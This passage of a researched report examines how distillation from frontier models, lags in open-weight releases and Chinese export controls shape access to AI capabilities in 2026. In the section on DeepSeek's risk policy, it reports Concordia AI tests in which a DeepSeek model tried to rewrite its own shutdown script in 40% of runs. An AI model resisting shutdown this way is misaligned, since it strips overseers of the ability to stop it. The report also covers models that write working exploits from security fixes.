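4. Fine-tune the student to predict the teacher's text, one token at a time.
5. Test the student on new problems and, if it has to be strong across many tasks, continue with RL.

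Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that good prompts are often the hardest part to get. Lambert worked on Olmo 3 and writes the newsletter Interconnects.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a typical project that Reuters found in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and compiled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had already pretrained.

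Distillation data costs little compared with pretraining. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens. If an API charged $10 per million tokens, they would cost $40,000. Alibaba pretrained even its small Qwen3-4B on about 9,000 times as many tokens. Anyone who uses such a model as a student gets the benefit of that training for free.

### What the text leaves out

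According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the term comes from a 2015 method in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In a common version, the loss for one token is

L = (1 − α)(−log q(y)) + α Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

where p is the teacher's probability, q the student's, y the token that actually comes next in the text, and v runs over the whole vocabulary. The number α sets how much the teacher counts. Suppose the teacher gives a letter the label "complaint" with 55% probability and "invoice" with 40%. Someone with the teacher's weights can train the student on both numbers, and so teach it that the letter is a borderline case. An API customer usually sees only the word "complaint". Some APIs return probabilities for the few likeliest tokens, but not for the full vocabulary.

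Even a poor teacher can be useful when the student trains on its full probabilities. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) describes pretraining a student with 1.7 billion weights with each of 24 teachers. Some teachers were smaller than the student or were trained on less text, but still improved it when the researchers chose α well.

Having the weights also allows on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates its own attempts and the teacher's probabilities show which tokens went wrong. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that labs use distillation from their own models to merge several RL-trained specialists into one.

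The other loss is the reasoning that providers hide. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights on outputs from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Trained on final answers alone, it solved 3.43% of a set of school-level word problems. Trained with the summarised reasoning that providers show customers, it solved about 52 to 55%. The contrast probably exaggerates what the summaries taught, because training on bare answers can make a small model skip reasoning steps it could have done. But it shows that a summary still contains much of what a student model needs.

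### Epoch AI's estimate

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that distillation may let a developer match a model's broad abilities with several times less compute, and its narrow abilities with far less still, though it called the evidence patchy. Besides the R1 distillations, it cited Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo's recipe, so its contribution to that saving was at most a factor of six. Epoch also cited OpenAI's "mini" models, which plausibly have several times fewer weights than the originals. In head-to-head votes, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

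OpenAI has full access to its own teachers, so an API customer might save less. The R1 case is closer to what a customer can do, because DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on ordinary written solutions, although Epoch AI states in a note that the process involved full token probabilities.

Epoch AI attaches four caveats:

- Abilities fade as the student gets smaller. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller kept the teacher's full range.
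- Developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, so the models do worse elsewhere.
- Frontier laboratories can keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers.
- Reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale RL, in which a model learns from its own attempts and not from another model's.

Practitioners agree on the last point. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a developer at Zyphra, a start-up that itself distils from other models, writes that distilled data mostly give later training a starting point and that the big improvements come from RL.

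If distillation saved a factor of five, a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute would still be a factor of two behind, and the company with $150 million a year, which Anthropic outspends roughly 250 times, would be a factor of 50 behind.

### The same student with different teachers

Experiments from 2026 measure this more directly because they keep the student model fixed. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 recorded agent sessions and published the data. The scores are percentages.

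| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 29.1 | 54.0 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 7.5 | 26.2 |
| Programming in several languages (Aider Polyglot) | 28.9 | 32.4 |
| Calling functions (BFCL) | 68.3 | 85.9 |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 6.8 | 47.8 |
| General assistance (GAIA) | 9.7 | 23.6 |
| Financial analysis (FinanceAgent) | 9.3 | 44.0 |
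| Average | 22.8 | 44.8 |

The average almost doubled, and the last five benchmarks weren't used to design the data. So a good recipe and a teacher can greatly improve a fixed base model when its developer has done little to train it for agent work. The resulting model still fails almost three quarters of the Terminal-Bench tasks.

Raoof and colleagues also compared teachers, using the smaller Qwen3-8B as the student. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest model they tried but the worst teacher. The best teacher was GLM-4.7, an open-weight model. The choice of tasks mattered even more. When they trained on 10,000 examples from each of 95 task sources, the best and worst sources led to SWE-bench scores about 30 points apart. One such training run took 160 chip-hours, or about $320 at $2 per chip-hour.

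*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a similarly surprising result, in which the strongest teacher produced a weaker student than a middling teacher did. On a benchmark of learning from material in the prompt, Kimi K3 had the highest score of the teachers, 27.0, but its student scored only 19.7. The middling teacher, given the same prompts, produced a student that scored 22.8. Kimi K3 reasons briefly, and its student learned to do the same without gaining the ability that makes brief reasoning work.

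*ForkLeft* (2026) found the opposite. The gain rose with each stronger teacher, from 2.9 points with Qwen3-4B to 4.9 with Qwen3-30B. All the teachers were Qwen models, which probably reason in similar ways. Differences in style may therefore explain the conflict, and a stronger teacher may help as long as the student can follow its reasoning. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) supports this reading. A student with 0.6 billion weights got little useful guidance from a much larger teacher and did better with correct solutions in its own style, while a student with 1.7 billion weights could benefit from a teacher with 8 billion.

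On narrow tasks, a tiny student can come close to much larger models. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes training Qwen3-0.6B on 401 news articles to choose labels from a fixed list. The best student scored 66.3, compared with about 68 for two 8-billion-weight models. The teacher was OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, used through a commercial service that also generated extra examples, so the result may not be due to the teacher alone. For reasoning, *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* reports notable gains from fewer than 920 examples, larger than those from RL alone on the same kind of base model.

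### Accusations and replies

The largest known cases involve companies that already pretrain strong base models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In June, it also accused Alibaba, in a letter described in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

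| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

The Washington think tank SCSP stresses in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that these are Anthropic's own counts. Nobody outside the company has verified them. Other American companies have made similar complaints. Lawfare mentions one case in which Google counted 100,000 queries to Gemini.

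Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000. That would be at most about 1% of the 30 trillion tokens Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. But it is many times the 20 billion tokens that Olmo 3's developers used for fine-tuning, so the data could matter a lot after pretraining. Interconnects considers DeepSeek's share negligible.

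The US government went further in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI named the same four companies plus StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), China's commerce ministry replied that the charge was groundless, that distillation is common practice and that American companies distil Chinese models too. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

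### How much of the catching-up it explains

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in the answer it gave.

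The timing fits the second view better. In the Epoch AI chart that SCSP reproduces, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", after most of that narrowing had happened. By November 2025, after a year of alleged campaigns, the gap had grown to about 9 points. The timing isn't conclusive, since Chinese developers could have used American outputs before late 2024 and might have fallen further behind without them.

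Some of the agencies' details are also doubtful. They write that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on outputs gathered between late 2024 and mid-2025, and they list GPT-5 among the teacher models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to have had much effect.

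In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand give another argument against distillation as the main cause. Anyone can now collect outputs from Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, so if outputs were enough, many laboratories would have caught up with those models. They also say a closed model can't easily supervise RL, because a large run involves millions of attempts, and grading them with a frontier model through an API would be slow and extremely expensive. They expect distillation to help most when a laboratory enters a field where it has little data, and to matter less as RL takes over more of training. But they concede that nobody has published a test of how much a frontier teacher adds when pretraining stays the same.

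### What providers do about it

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict the use of outputs to build competing models. Providers also hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and Google stopped showing Gemini's in full, probably to prevent such use. Anthropic says it looks for suspicious patterns of use, shares warning signs with other companies, checks certain kinds of account more strictly and is developing ways to make outputs less useful for training.

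These measures have not stopped large campaigns. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The alleged Alibaba campaign began in late April, two months after Anthropic had announced its defences, and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day.

Changing the outputs has worked poorly so far against distillation. *DistillGuard* (2026) reports that most of nine defences of this kind failed against even simple distillation. Only removing the step-by-step reasoning worked, and it cut the teacher's accuracy in mathematics from 78.4% to 12.6%. A provider can avoid that loss by hiding the reasoning instead of removing it. Allouah and colleagues found that existing defences look much weaker against a student whose developers adapt to them. Libon, Peetathawatchai and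 colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* of a false sense of security when a defence's designers assume too weak an opponent. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which would also harm honest customers suspected by mistake.

A provider can prevent most distillation by not offering the model through an API. According to Interconnects, a leading laboratory is unlikely to give up its API business.

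### When outputs are enough

Outputs are enough if the student is already fairly close to the teacher's level, the task is narrow and the actor has dependable access to a suitable teacher. The hobbyist sorting letters meets all three conditions. Having a strong model label 1,000 letters at 2,000 tokens each would cost $20 at the price assumed above, and a small model on the hobbyist's own card could then do the sorting.

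The hobbyist's model may be too weak to learn how to repair a large program from the teacher's sessions. The team with $1 million has a better chance because it can fine-tune a student with 32 billion weights, as Raoof and colleagues did. At 30,000 tokens per session, 100,000 sessions would cost $30,000, and the team can test several teachers on a small sample before buying the rest.

The company with $150 million a year could easily afford 100 billion tokens, which would cost $1 million. To build a general model that competes with its teacher, it would still need a strong base model and a lot of RL, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would be an obstacle. Using an open-weight teacher avoids those terms and the risk that a provider closes the account. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that Thinking Machines could lawfully learn from Kimi K2.5 in this way.

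## Estimate what a halt in open-weight releases would do

Cursor built Composer on Kimi K2.5, Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on the same model's outputs, and the hobbyist's letter sorter would start from a free Qwen model. All three depend on companies that could stop giving models away. After a halt, models already downloaded would still work, so the loss would build up slowly. Its size would depend on how far open models trail closed ones today, how fast closed models improve, and how much outsiders can improve old weights.

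### Who releases the strongest open weights

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, and Xiaomi and DeepSeek also release strong models. In the United States, the main companies releasing open models are Nvidia and Thinking Machines. OpenAI and Google release some too, but Krywko notes that they keep their most capable models closed.

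Kimi K3.1 Pro was close to the frontier when Moonshot presented it in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives its score on Artificial Analysis' index as 55. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. By early December, EconoTimes put the model at 46 to 47, about 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. The lower score probably reflects a new version of the index, but the wider gap suggests that closed models had also improved within six weeks.

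### Why estimates of the gap run from one month to eighteen

Epoch AI and others have estimated how many months open models trail the frontier. The blogger scaling01 gives an estimate in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one from the UK AI Security Institute. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* quotes an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives Nathan Lambert's estimate.

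| Source | Comparison | Date in 2026 | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' index | July | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, general ability | May | 4 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, general ability | July | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Semafor | Best open models, cyber tasks | August | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | October | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | September | About 7 |
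| Axios | China's most dangerous cyber abilities | May | 6 to 12 |
| Interconnects | Open models in general | March | 6 to 18 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index, and Chinese developers train heavily for both. The general-ability rows use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers more subjects and allows for how hard each benchmark is. It gives every model an ability θ and every benchmark a difficulty b and a slope a, chosen so that the expected scores

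1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

fit the real ones as well as possible. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A hard benchmark therefore reveals more about strong models than one that they all nearly complete.

Gaps also tend to be larger on private tests, because developers can't train on the questions. On FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly secret, Kimi K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and faults in the hosting software can lower the score.

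Most of the figures in the table measure how long ago a closed model reached the level that open models have now. Forward projections give a longer lag. scaling01 projects that Moonshot and Z.ai will match Claude Mythos Preview about nine months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and the trend for Chinese models as a whole gives 11 months. Release dates also understate the lead, since Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement.

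Amodei's and Lambert's figures are judgements, not measurements, and Amodei's company competes with open models. The best-supported estimate for most purposes is a lag of four to seven months. The lag is probably longer for mathematics and for tasks unlike those in the public benchmarks.

### Released weights stay while the frontier moves

A halt in open-weight releases would only stop new models from being added to those already available. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. Automated downloads surely inflate that number, but nobody can recall the copies that have been downloaded.

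Between releases, the lag grows even without a halt. Suppose a developer releases a model every T months, and each one is L months behind the frontier on its first day. Just before the next release the lag is L + T, and on average it is

L + T/2

With L at 5 months and T at 6, the average is 8 months and the worst is 11. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, reports that Moonshot's interval between flagship models could grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. With a twelve-month interval, the average would be 11 months and the worst 17. For someone who depended on Moonshot alone, that interval would be the same as a one-year halt, but releases from other developers fill some of it in practice.

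We can also estimate the effect of a halt in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in April 2026, a gain of about 1 point a month. In May, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points, or four months. If the frontier kept gaining 1 point a month, a year's halt would widen that gap to about 20 points. Dividing the 8 points by the four months would instead give 2 points a month and a gap of 8 + 24 = 32 points, but that rate is about twice the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

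Dividing the whole gap between an open model and the frontier by the open model's lag overstates the frontier's speed, because closed models usually jump past the level that an open model later reaches. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, 6.6 points below GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi K2.6's score five months earlier with 153.5, so almost 2 points of the gap already existed at the start of those five months.

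Newer scores give a smaller gap to start from. scaling01 calculates a preliminary 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2, and puts Claude Fable 5 at 160. If the gap starts at about 5 points, the frontier gains f points a year and outsiders add e points a year to the frozen weights, then after t years the gap is

5 + (f − e) × t

OpenAI's record of post-training an unchanged base model suggests how large e could be. GPT-4o scored 129.4 in November 2024, and GPT-5, which SemiAnalysis says uses the same base model, scored 20.6 points more nine months later. But much of that gain came from introducing reasoning training, which Kimi K3 has already had. More recently, further post-training raised K3's score on Moonshot AI's own test of long coding tasks from 55.95% to 61.2% in three months, according to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Outsiders without Moonshot's budget would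 probably gain less. The last column of the table assumes that e is 5 ECI points a year, which is a guess.

| Pace of the frontier | Points a year | Gap after a year, nothing added | Gap after a year, 5 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 12 | 17 | 12 |
| Anthropic's trend without Mythos Preview | 18 | 23 | 18 |
| Anthropic's trend with Mythos Preview | 25 | 30 | 25 |

For comparison, GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot of 2024, is 18 points below o3, one of the first strong reasoning models, which OpenAI released in April 2025. A year's halt would therefore probably leave open models behind by about the same amount. That would make them much worse at repairing large programs but would not affect how well they sort letters.

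The gap would grow more slowly if the leaders slowed down. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to gain time for safety work.

### If Chinese laboratories stop

Chinese laboratories could stop releasing open weights because of China's draft export controls or for commercial reasons. The best new open models would then come from Nvidia, Thinking Machines, Google and OpenAI, whose models have been weaker. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 in August 2025, while a Qwen model Alibaba had released eleven days earlier scored 145.8. If American open models are still about 5 points behind and gain 1 point a month, the last Chinese release would remain the best open model for around five months.

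A halt would hardly affect people who fine-tune small models. In April, Google's Gemma 4 31B was about level with Qwen3.5 27B, so a hobbyist could switch from Qwen to Gemma and retrain a LoRA add-on for a few dollars. Larger projects can switch too. People's Daily reports that AI Singapore, which had adapted Meta's Llama for South-East Asian languages, built a later model on Alibaba's Qwen. It could presumably move back to an American model, but it would have to repeat the training.

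Researchers would have fewer kinds of models to study, and studies of the largest models would have to rely on ageing Chinese ones. But researchers might gain from working with Olmo, whose developers publish training data and code that Chinese laboratories usually keep private.

A company like Cursor would lose the most, since Cursor chose Kimi for its strength in programming, where even Inkling trailed GLM-5.2 by a wide margin in July. Such a company could keep training Kimi K3.1 Pro, switch to a weaker American base or pretrain its own, as Cursor had already started to do.

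Misuse would change little at first, because criminals would keep the models they already have. Later, the AI capabilities available to them would depend on what American companies chose to release. One of those companies, Thinking Machines, already waits for outside safety tests before it releases weights.

### If all the leading releasers stop

After a halt, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and their contemporaries would remain the best open models for a long time. Universities and small companies could keep releasing their own models, but these would first have to catch up with the existing ones. Even Arcee's Trinity Large only matched a base model that was six months old.

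The hobbyist would still see some progress. Anyone with enough hardware could distil Kimi K3.1 Pro into smaller models, so models that run on a gaming card could keep improving until they had made up most of their roughly four-month lag behind the largest open models. After that, progress would have to come from better training methods and from new data written by people or by closed models. A frozen model would also lack information about later events and software, though retrieval and continued pretraining can supply some of it.

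As the gap widened, the team with $1 million would have more reason to choose a strong closed model over deep changes to an open one. Fine-tuning that adds 20 points on a narrow task beats a closed model that starts 8 points ahead, but not one that starts 25 points ahead. The team would then want closed models that it could fine-tune, but OpenAI is ending that service. Other developers might offer it instead by selling training on unreleased weights, as Thinking Machines briefly did.

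Researchers could still study the internals of models whose weights were already released. But they would learn less each year about the systems most people use, unless laboratories let outsiders study closed models under supervision. A company with moderate resources could pretrain an adequate base model, alone or by sharing the cost with similar companies. Demand for stolen weights would also rise. People quickly began using LLaMA after its weights leaked, when nothing comparable was free.

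Hacking is the clearest example of how a halt would affect misuse. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A halt would leave that ability available to everyone, but defenders can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

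A halt would do more to limit abilities that open models don't have yet. Now, anyone with enough hardware can get a new hacking skill about half a year after it first appears in a closed model. Without new releases, a criminal would have to steal weights, misuse a closed service or pay for pretraining. Misuse of closed services is already common. Semafor cites a report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria plan attacks with AI, mostly closed models. Defenders who can use only open models would also get no newer ones, so a halt would help well-connected defenders more than a small hospital with confidential data.

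### If releases continue, but late or for a fee

Late releases are already likely. Cornelißen reports that Z.ai planned GLM-5.5 for November but now aims for the end of the year, and that new US limits on computing power abroad could push it into 2027. Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. These dates come from unnamed insiders. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have shut Moonshot out, so it now distils from other companies' models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, estimates that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

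Safety reviews can also delay releases. DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 that requires separate approval for online use and for open weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek compares each new model with the best current open and closed models in four risk areas, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. 刘 sets out the conditions for releasing the weights.

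| Level | The new model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, below the closed frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the closed frontier | Approval, plus evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

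DeepSeek runs these tests without the filters of its online service, because anyone who downloads the weights does not get them. In tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

Because the policy compares each model with what others have released, one company's release decisions affect another's. When Moonshot releases a stronger model, more of DeepSeek's models fall into L1 and face the lightest review. If every other company stopped releasing models, the comparison model would stay the same, and almost every new DeepSeek flagship would need the committee's approval. A partial halt could therefore slow even a company that wanted to continue. However, most of the committee's members are DeepSeek staff, so a strong commercial interest in a release could weaken the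 review.

A developer can also remove a dangerous skill from a model before releasing it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking-related training data before releasing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that the company measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately lowered it. Outsiders could try to train the skill back in, which would be easiest if the model still occasionally succeeds.

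Charging for open-weight releases would cost most users little. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) describes the bank's idea of "paid weights", under which Moonshot and Zhipu would charge cloud companies for hosting their models. Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro's output for $10 per million tokens. If other hosts charged the same and passed on a 20% fee, the price would rise to $12. A job of five million tokens would cost the hobbyist $10 more, and a company that generates 100 billion tokens a year would pay another $200,000. People who run the weights on their own machines might pay no fee.

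Under either change, most fine-tuners and researchers could carry on with somewhat older models or somewhat higher bills. A company that competes on having the newest model would suffer more from a six-month delay than from a fee. Criminals would get new abilities later, and the makers of browsers and other software would have more time to use closed models to find flaws in their products first.

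### Why companies release models, and why some stop

One company's decision can delay outsiders' access to a strong base model by months. Meta released Llama 4 for download in April 2025, but a year later it offered Muse Spark only as a service. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI, 3.5 points more than Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released twelve days later. If Meta had released the weights, they would probably have been the best available. Outsiders got a model of about that level when Kimi K3 came out in July, so Meta's choice delayed them by roughly three and a half months, though the scores are too uncertain for an exact figure.

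Alibaba releases the weights of small models such as Qwen3.6 27B, but Epoch AI lists the larger Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. This helps hobbyists but not a company like Cursor.

The main reason to stop releasing open weights is financial. Interconnects argues that very few businesses earn anything by building open models, while competing at the highest level costs billions. According to Dina, Moonshot and Zhipu earn almost nothing when other companies host their models. Nvidia is the clear exception, because people who build on open models buy its chips.

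Moonshot's reasons for releasing its weights are less direct. Krywko quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who argues that the release lets Moonshot, which is short of hardware, benefit from other companies' machines. Releasing the weights also spreads the model and the company's influence, and Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access. Many customers pay for convenience even when the weights are free, as Interconnects observes of Moonshot's and Z.ai's coding subscriptions.

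US chip controls strengthen this motive, since a laboratory short of chips gains more from letting others run its models on theirs. The controls also make it harder to train the next model. If Moonshot acquired enough hardware to serve everyone itself, it would have less reason to release its best weights. New investors could also make open releases less attractive. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October. The money could pay for many more open models, but investors will eventually want a return.

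### Forecasts of a halt

Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, observers have predicted that Beijing would force Chinese laboratories to close their models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the releases kept coming. In July 2026, Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported analysts' warnings that the rules might soon change. Nine days later, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for "open source and openness". Since then, Moonshot has released two flagship models, and DeepSeek's new policy commits the company to open weights.

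These forecasts have been wrong for almost two years, which is a reason to doubt the next one, but a ban could still come. Webster notes that Xi's speech also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two aims. The forecasters' main argument is also stronger now, because models that can write working attacks for $1,000 are a better reason for a ban than R1 was.

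Lambert's more cautious forecast of March 2026 has been more accurate. He expected the gap to grow, and Epoch AI's measure of the average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four by May 2026. Kimi K3's lag in July was 4.4 to 5.3 months. But the rise is small compared with the uncertainty, and Kimi K3.1 Pro briefly nearly closed the gap on one index. Lambert also expected the field to shrink to a few strong releasers, which has not happened yet. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three more large Chinese technology companies have begun developing their own language models, although they may not release them openly.

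Judging by the record so far, closures will probably be partial and temporary. Meta stopped releasing open weights and Alibaba held back its larger models, but other companies soon released comparable models. An actor planning for 2027 should therefore expect open models to arrive later and with more conditions. It should also keep a copy of the best weights it can run, along with its training data and test problems, so that it can switch to another base model or keep using the old one.

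## Decide where control over diffusion can act

Developers, cloud companies and governments decide whether outsiders get newer models, and they can act at five points.

| Point of control | Who holds it | What it can stop | Can it be reversed? | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to release weights | The developer, or a government that forbids the release | All outside use of the weights | Withholding can, a release cannot | No local use, no deep changes |
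| Security of unreleased weights | The developer | Theft and leaks | A theft cannot | Almost none |
| API and fine-tuning access | The provider | Use by particular people or for particular purposes | Yes, almost at once | Refusals, checks, sudden loss of a model |
| Hosting and computing power | Cloud companies, chip makers, governments that license exports | Large training runs, use of the largest models | Yes, but not for chips already delivered | Licences, delays, higher prices |
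| Publication of methods | Researchers and their employers | Quick copying of a recipe | Secrecy can, publication cannot | Slower research, fewer newcomers |

### What one developer gains by waiting

Suppose a developer could release a model today but waits r months, and another company releases an equally good one after s months. The wait then delays outsiders by

min(r, s)

months. If the developer waits a year and a competitor needs five months, the delay is only five months. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed delayed outsiders by about three and a half. Good security for unreleased weights, such as RAND's higher levels, has the same limit, because a thief who fails can download a similar model once someone releases one.

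If all the leading releasers stopped together, s could grow to years. A government that can stop several companies at once therefore has much more control than any one developer.

### China's draft export controls

China's government is in that position, since most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Webster is certain that it could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because the state already closely monitors who is online and what they post. Hacking that threatens Chinese interests seems more likely to change them.

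On 16 October 2026 two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. AI that generates malicious code would also be prohibited, while AI that helps find software flaws would be restricted, meaning exporters would need a licence. Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports how the commerce ministry would treat each way of taking a restricted model abroad.

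| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Small version running on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open source or papers | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence, almost as soon as the developer reports it |
| Installation in the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
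| Other local installation abroad | Ordinary licence |

A foreign hospital could keep using a restricted Chinese model through an API, or download it after an open release. If the developer had not released the weights, it would need a licence to install the model on the hospital's own servers. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, the ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

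Even automatic licences give officials a procedure that they could later tighten. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is showing that it can shut off the supply, without doing so now. Much will depend on how officials classify general models. GLM-5.3 can turn published security fixes into working attacks, which might count as finding flaws or as generating malicious code. No licence would be available if it counted as generating malicious code.

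The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final list appears to have followed by early December. Until one takes effect, a notice from China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires exporters to register transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes of control. They also have to state the recipient, the purpose and the expected price.

So far the draft has not stopped open releases. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after it appeared. The draft is also milder than an idea officials discussed earlier in the year. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

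### The American record

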